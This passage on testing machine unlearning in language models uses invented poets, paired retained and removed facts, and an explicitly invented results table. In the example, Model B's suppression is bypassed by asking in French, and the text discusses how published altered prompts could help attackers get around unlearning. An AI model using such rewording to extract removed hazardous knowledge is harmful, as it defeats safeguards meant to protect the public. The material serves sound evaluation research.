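Suppose a tester invents 40 poets, with ten facts about each, and trains a model on all of them. The tester then applies a method that tries to remove the model's knowledge of 20 of the poets, including one named Marit Oduya. The tester also trains a reference model on only the other 20.

One of the 200 facts to be removed is that *The Salt Ledger* is in rhyme royal. The answer key accepts either the name of the form or the number of lines per stanza. Each removed fact is paired with one that the model should keep, in this case that *The Quarry Hours*, by Ivo Tarrant, is in ottava rima, which has eight-line stanzas. The tester words both questions in the same seven ways, has people check them, and keeps the pairs that the original model answers reliably in every version.

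Two further controls are useful. The first is a question about how many lines a stanza of rhyme royal has, because a model that has lost this general fact can't help the composer even if it retains knowledge of Oduya. The second is a question about Tarrant that also mentions Oduya, to test whether the name alone makes the answer worse.

The table shows invented results for three unlearned models. Each number is the average probability of the right answer. When a question has four options, their probabilities add up to 1, so random guessing gives 0.25.

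| Prompt | Original | Reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed facts, usual quiz item | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| No subject heading | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| No answer options | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Everyday words | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| In French | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Inside another task | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
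| All five changes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Retained facts, usual quiz item | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Retained facts, all five changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

All three models look equally successful on the usual quiz item. Model A also matches the reference model on every altered prompt and keeps the facts about the other poets. Erasure should produce this pattern, but so would suppression on all prompts, so the tester would still need to check whether further training brings the facts back.

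Model B's suppression depends on cues. Its residual access is about 2% on the usual quiz item, but 81% when the question is in French and 73% with all five changes. The other single changes have almost no effect, so English seems to be the cue that matters. Oduya's name alone can't be enough to suppress the answer, because the French question contains it too.

If only the row with all five changes had risen, and not the French row, any one of several cues could be enough to trigger suppression. The tester would then put the cues back one at a time.

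Model C has general damage. It looks at least as good as Model A on removed facts, but it has lost more than half of its accuracy on facts it should have kept. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it still knows about Oduya. It also scores slightly below the reference model on removed facts when all five changes are made. General damage explains this better than a learned habit of avoiding the right answer, because accuracy fell far more on retained facts.

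Real results will rarely be this clear-cut. A method may erase some facts and suppress others, so the tester should check the scores for individual facts as well as the averages.

### Costs and objections

This design has 2,800 prompts (seven versions of 400 questions). Running them on a few small models takes little compute, but checking them takes about 93 hours in total if two people each spend a minute on every prompt. Published benchmarks grow in the same way. Qian and colleagues describe one, FaithUn, in which 664 basic questions led to 8,377 paraphrased, multi-step and same-answer ones.

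Using fewer facts to save money makes the results much noisier. With 200 four-option questions and accuracy near chance, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two versions is about 3 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5. With only TOFU's 20 questions about one author, it is about 10 points, and rewording the same 20 questions doesn't solve this.

Another objection is that strict filtering leaves only easy material. If the original model can't answer questions in a language it handles poorly, the tester has to drop them, and the test can't measure removal in that language. A later model might handle that language well. The tester should therefore report how many questions they dropped from each version.

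Public test sets also become less useful over time, because later models may train on them. A model that has memorized a published question may answer the original wording and fail on a paraphrase, even if nobody has tried to remove anything. A reference model may also learn the facts it is supposed to lack if its filtered training data still contains the published questions and answers. Testers can avoid these problems by using invented authors, publishing the method and creating new authors for every test. Keeping the questions private also works, but other researchers then can't check them for errors.

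A good test item on a hazardous subject may also help an attacker. WMDP therefore uses proxy questions, which are safer to publish but less direct. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions about hazardous knowledge, not whether it can help carry out a harmful act.

A set of altered prompts could show people how to get around the unlearning in a particular model. Hu, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that BLUR could help attackers break weakly protected models, but they published it because they think researchers need to know about the weaknesses. Publishing such prompts is easier to defend for questions about Harry Potter than for dangerous biology. For hazardous material, a tester could publish the scores and the kinds of change made to the prompts, but show the prompts themselves only to approved evaluators. Li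 and colleagues proposed a similar restriction for models that keep their hazardous knowledge.

Harmless substitutes avoid most of the danger, but results for invented poets may not carry over to facts learned in ordinary training. The obscure historical events that Singh and colleagues used are a useful compromise, because they are harmless and the models learned about them in ordinary training. But a reference model for them would have to be trained from scratch on data that omits those events.
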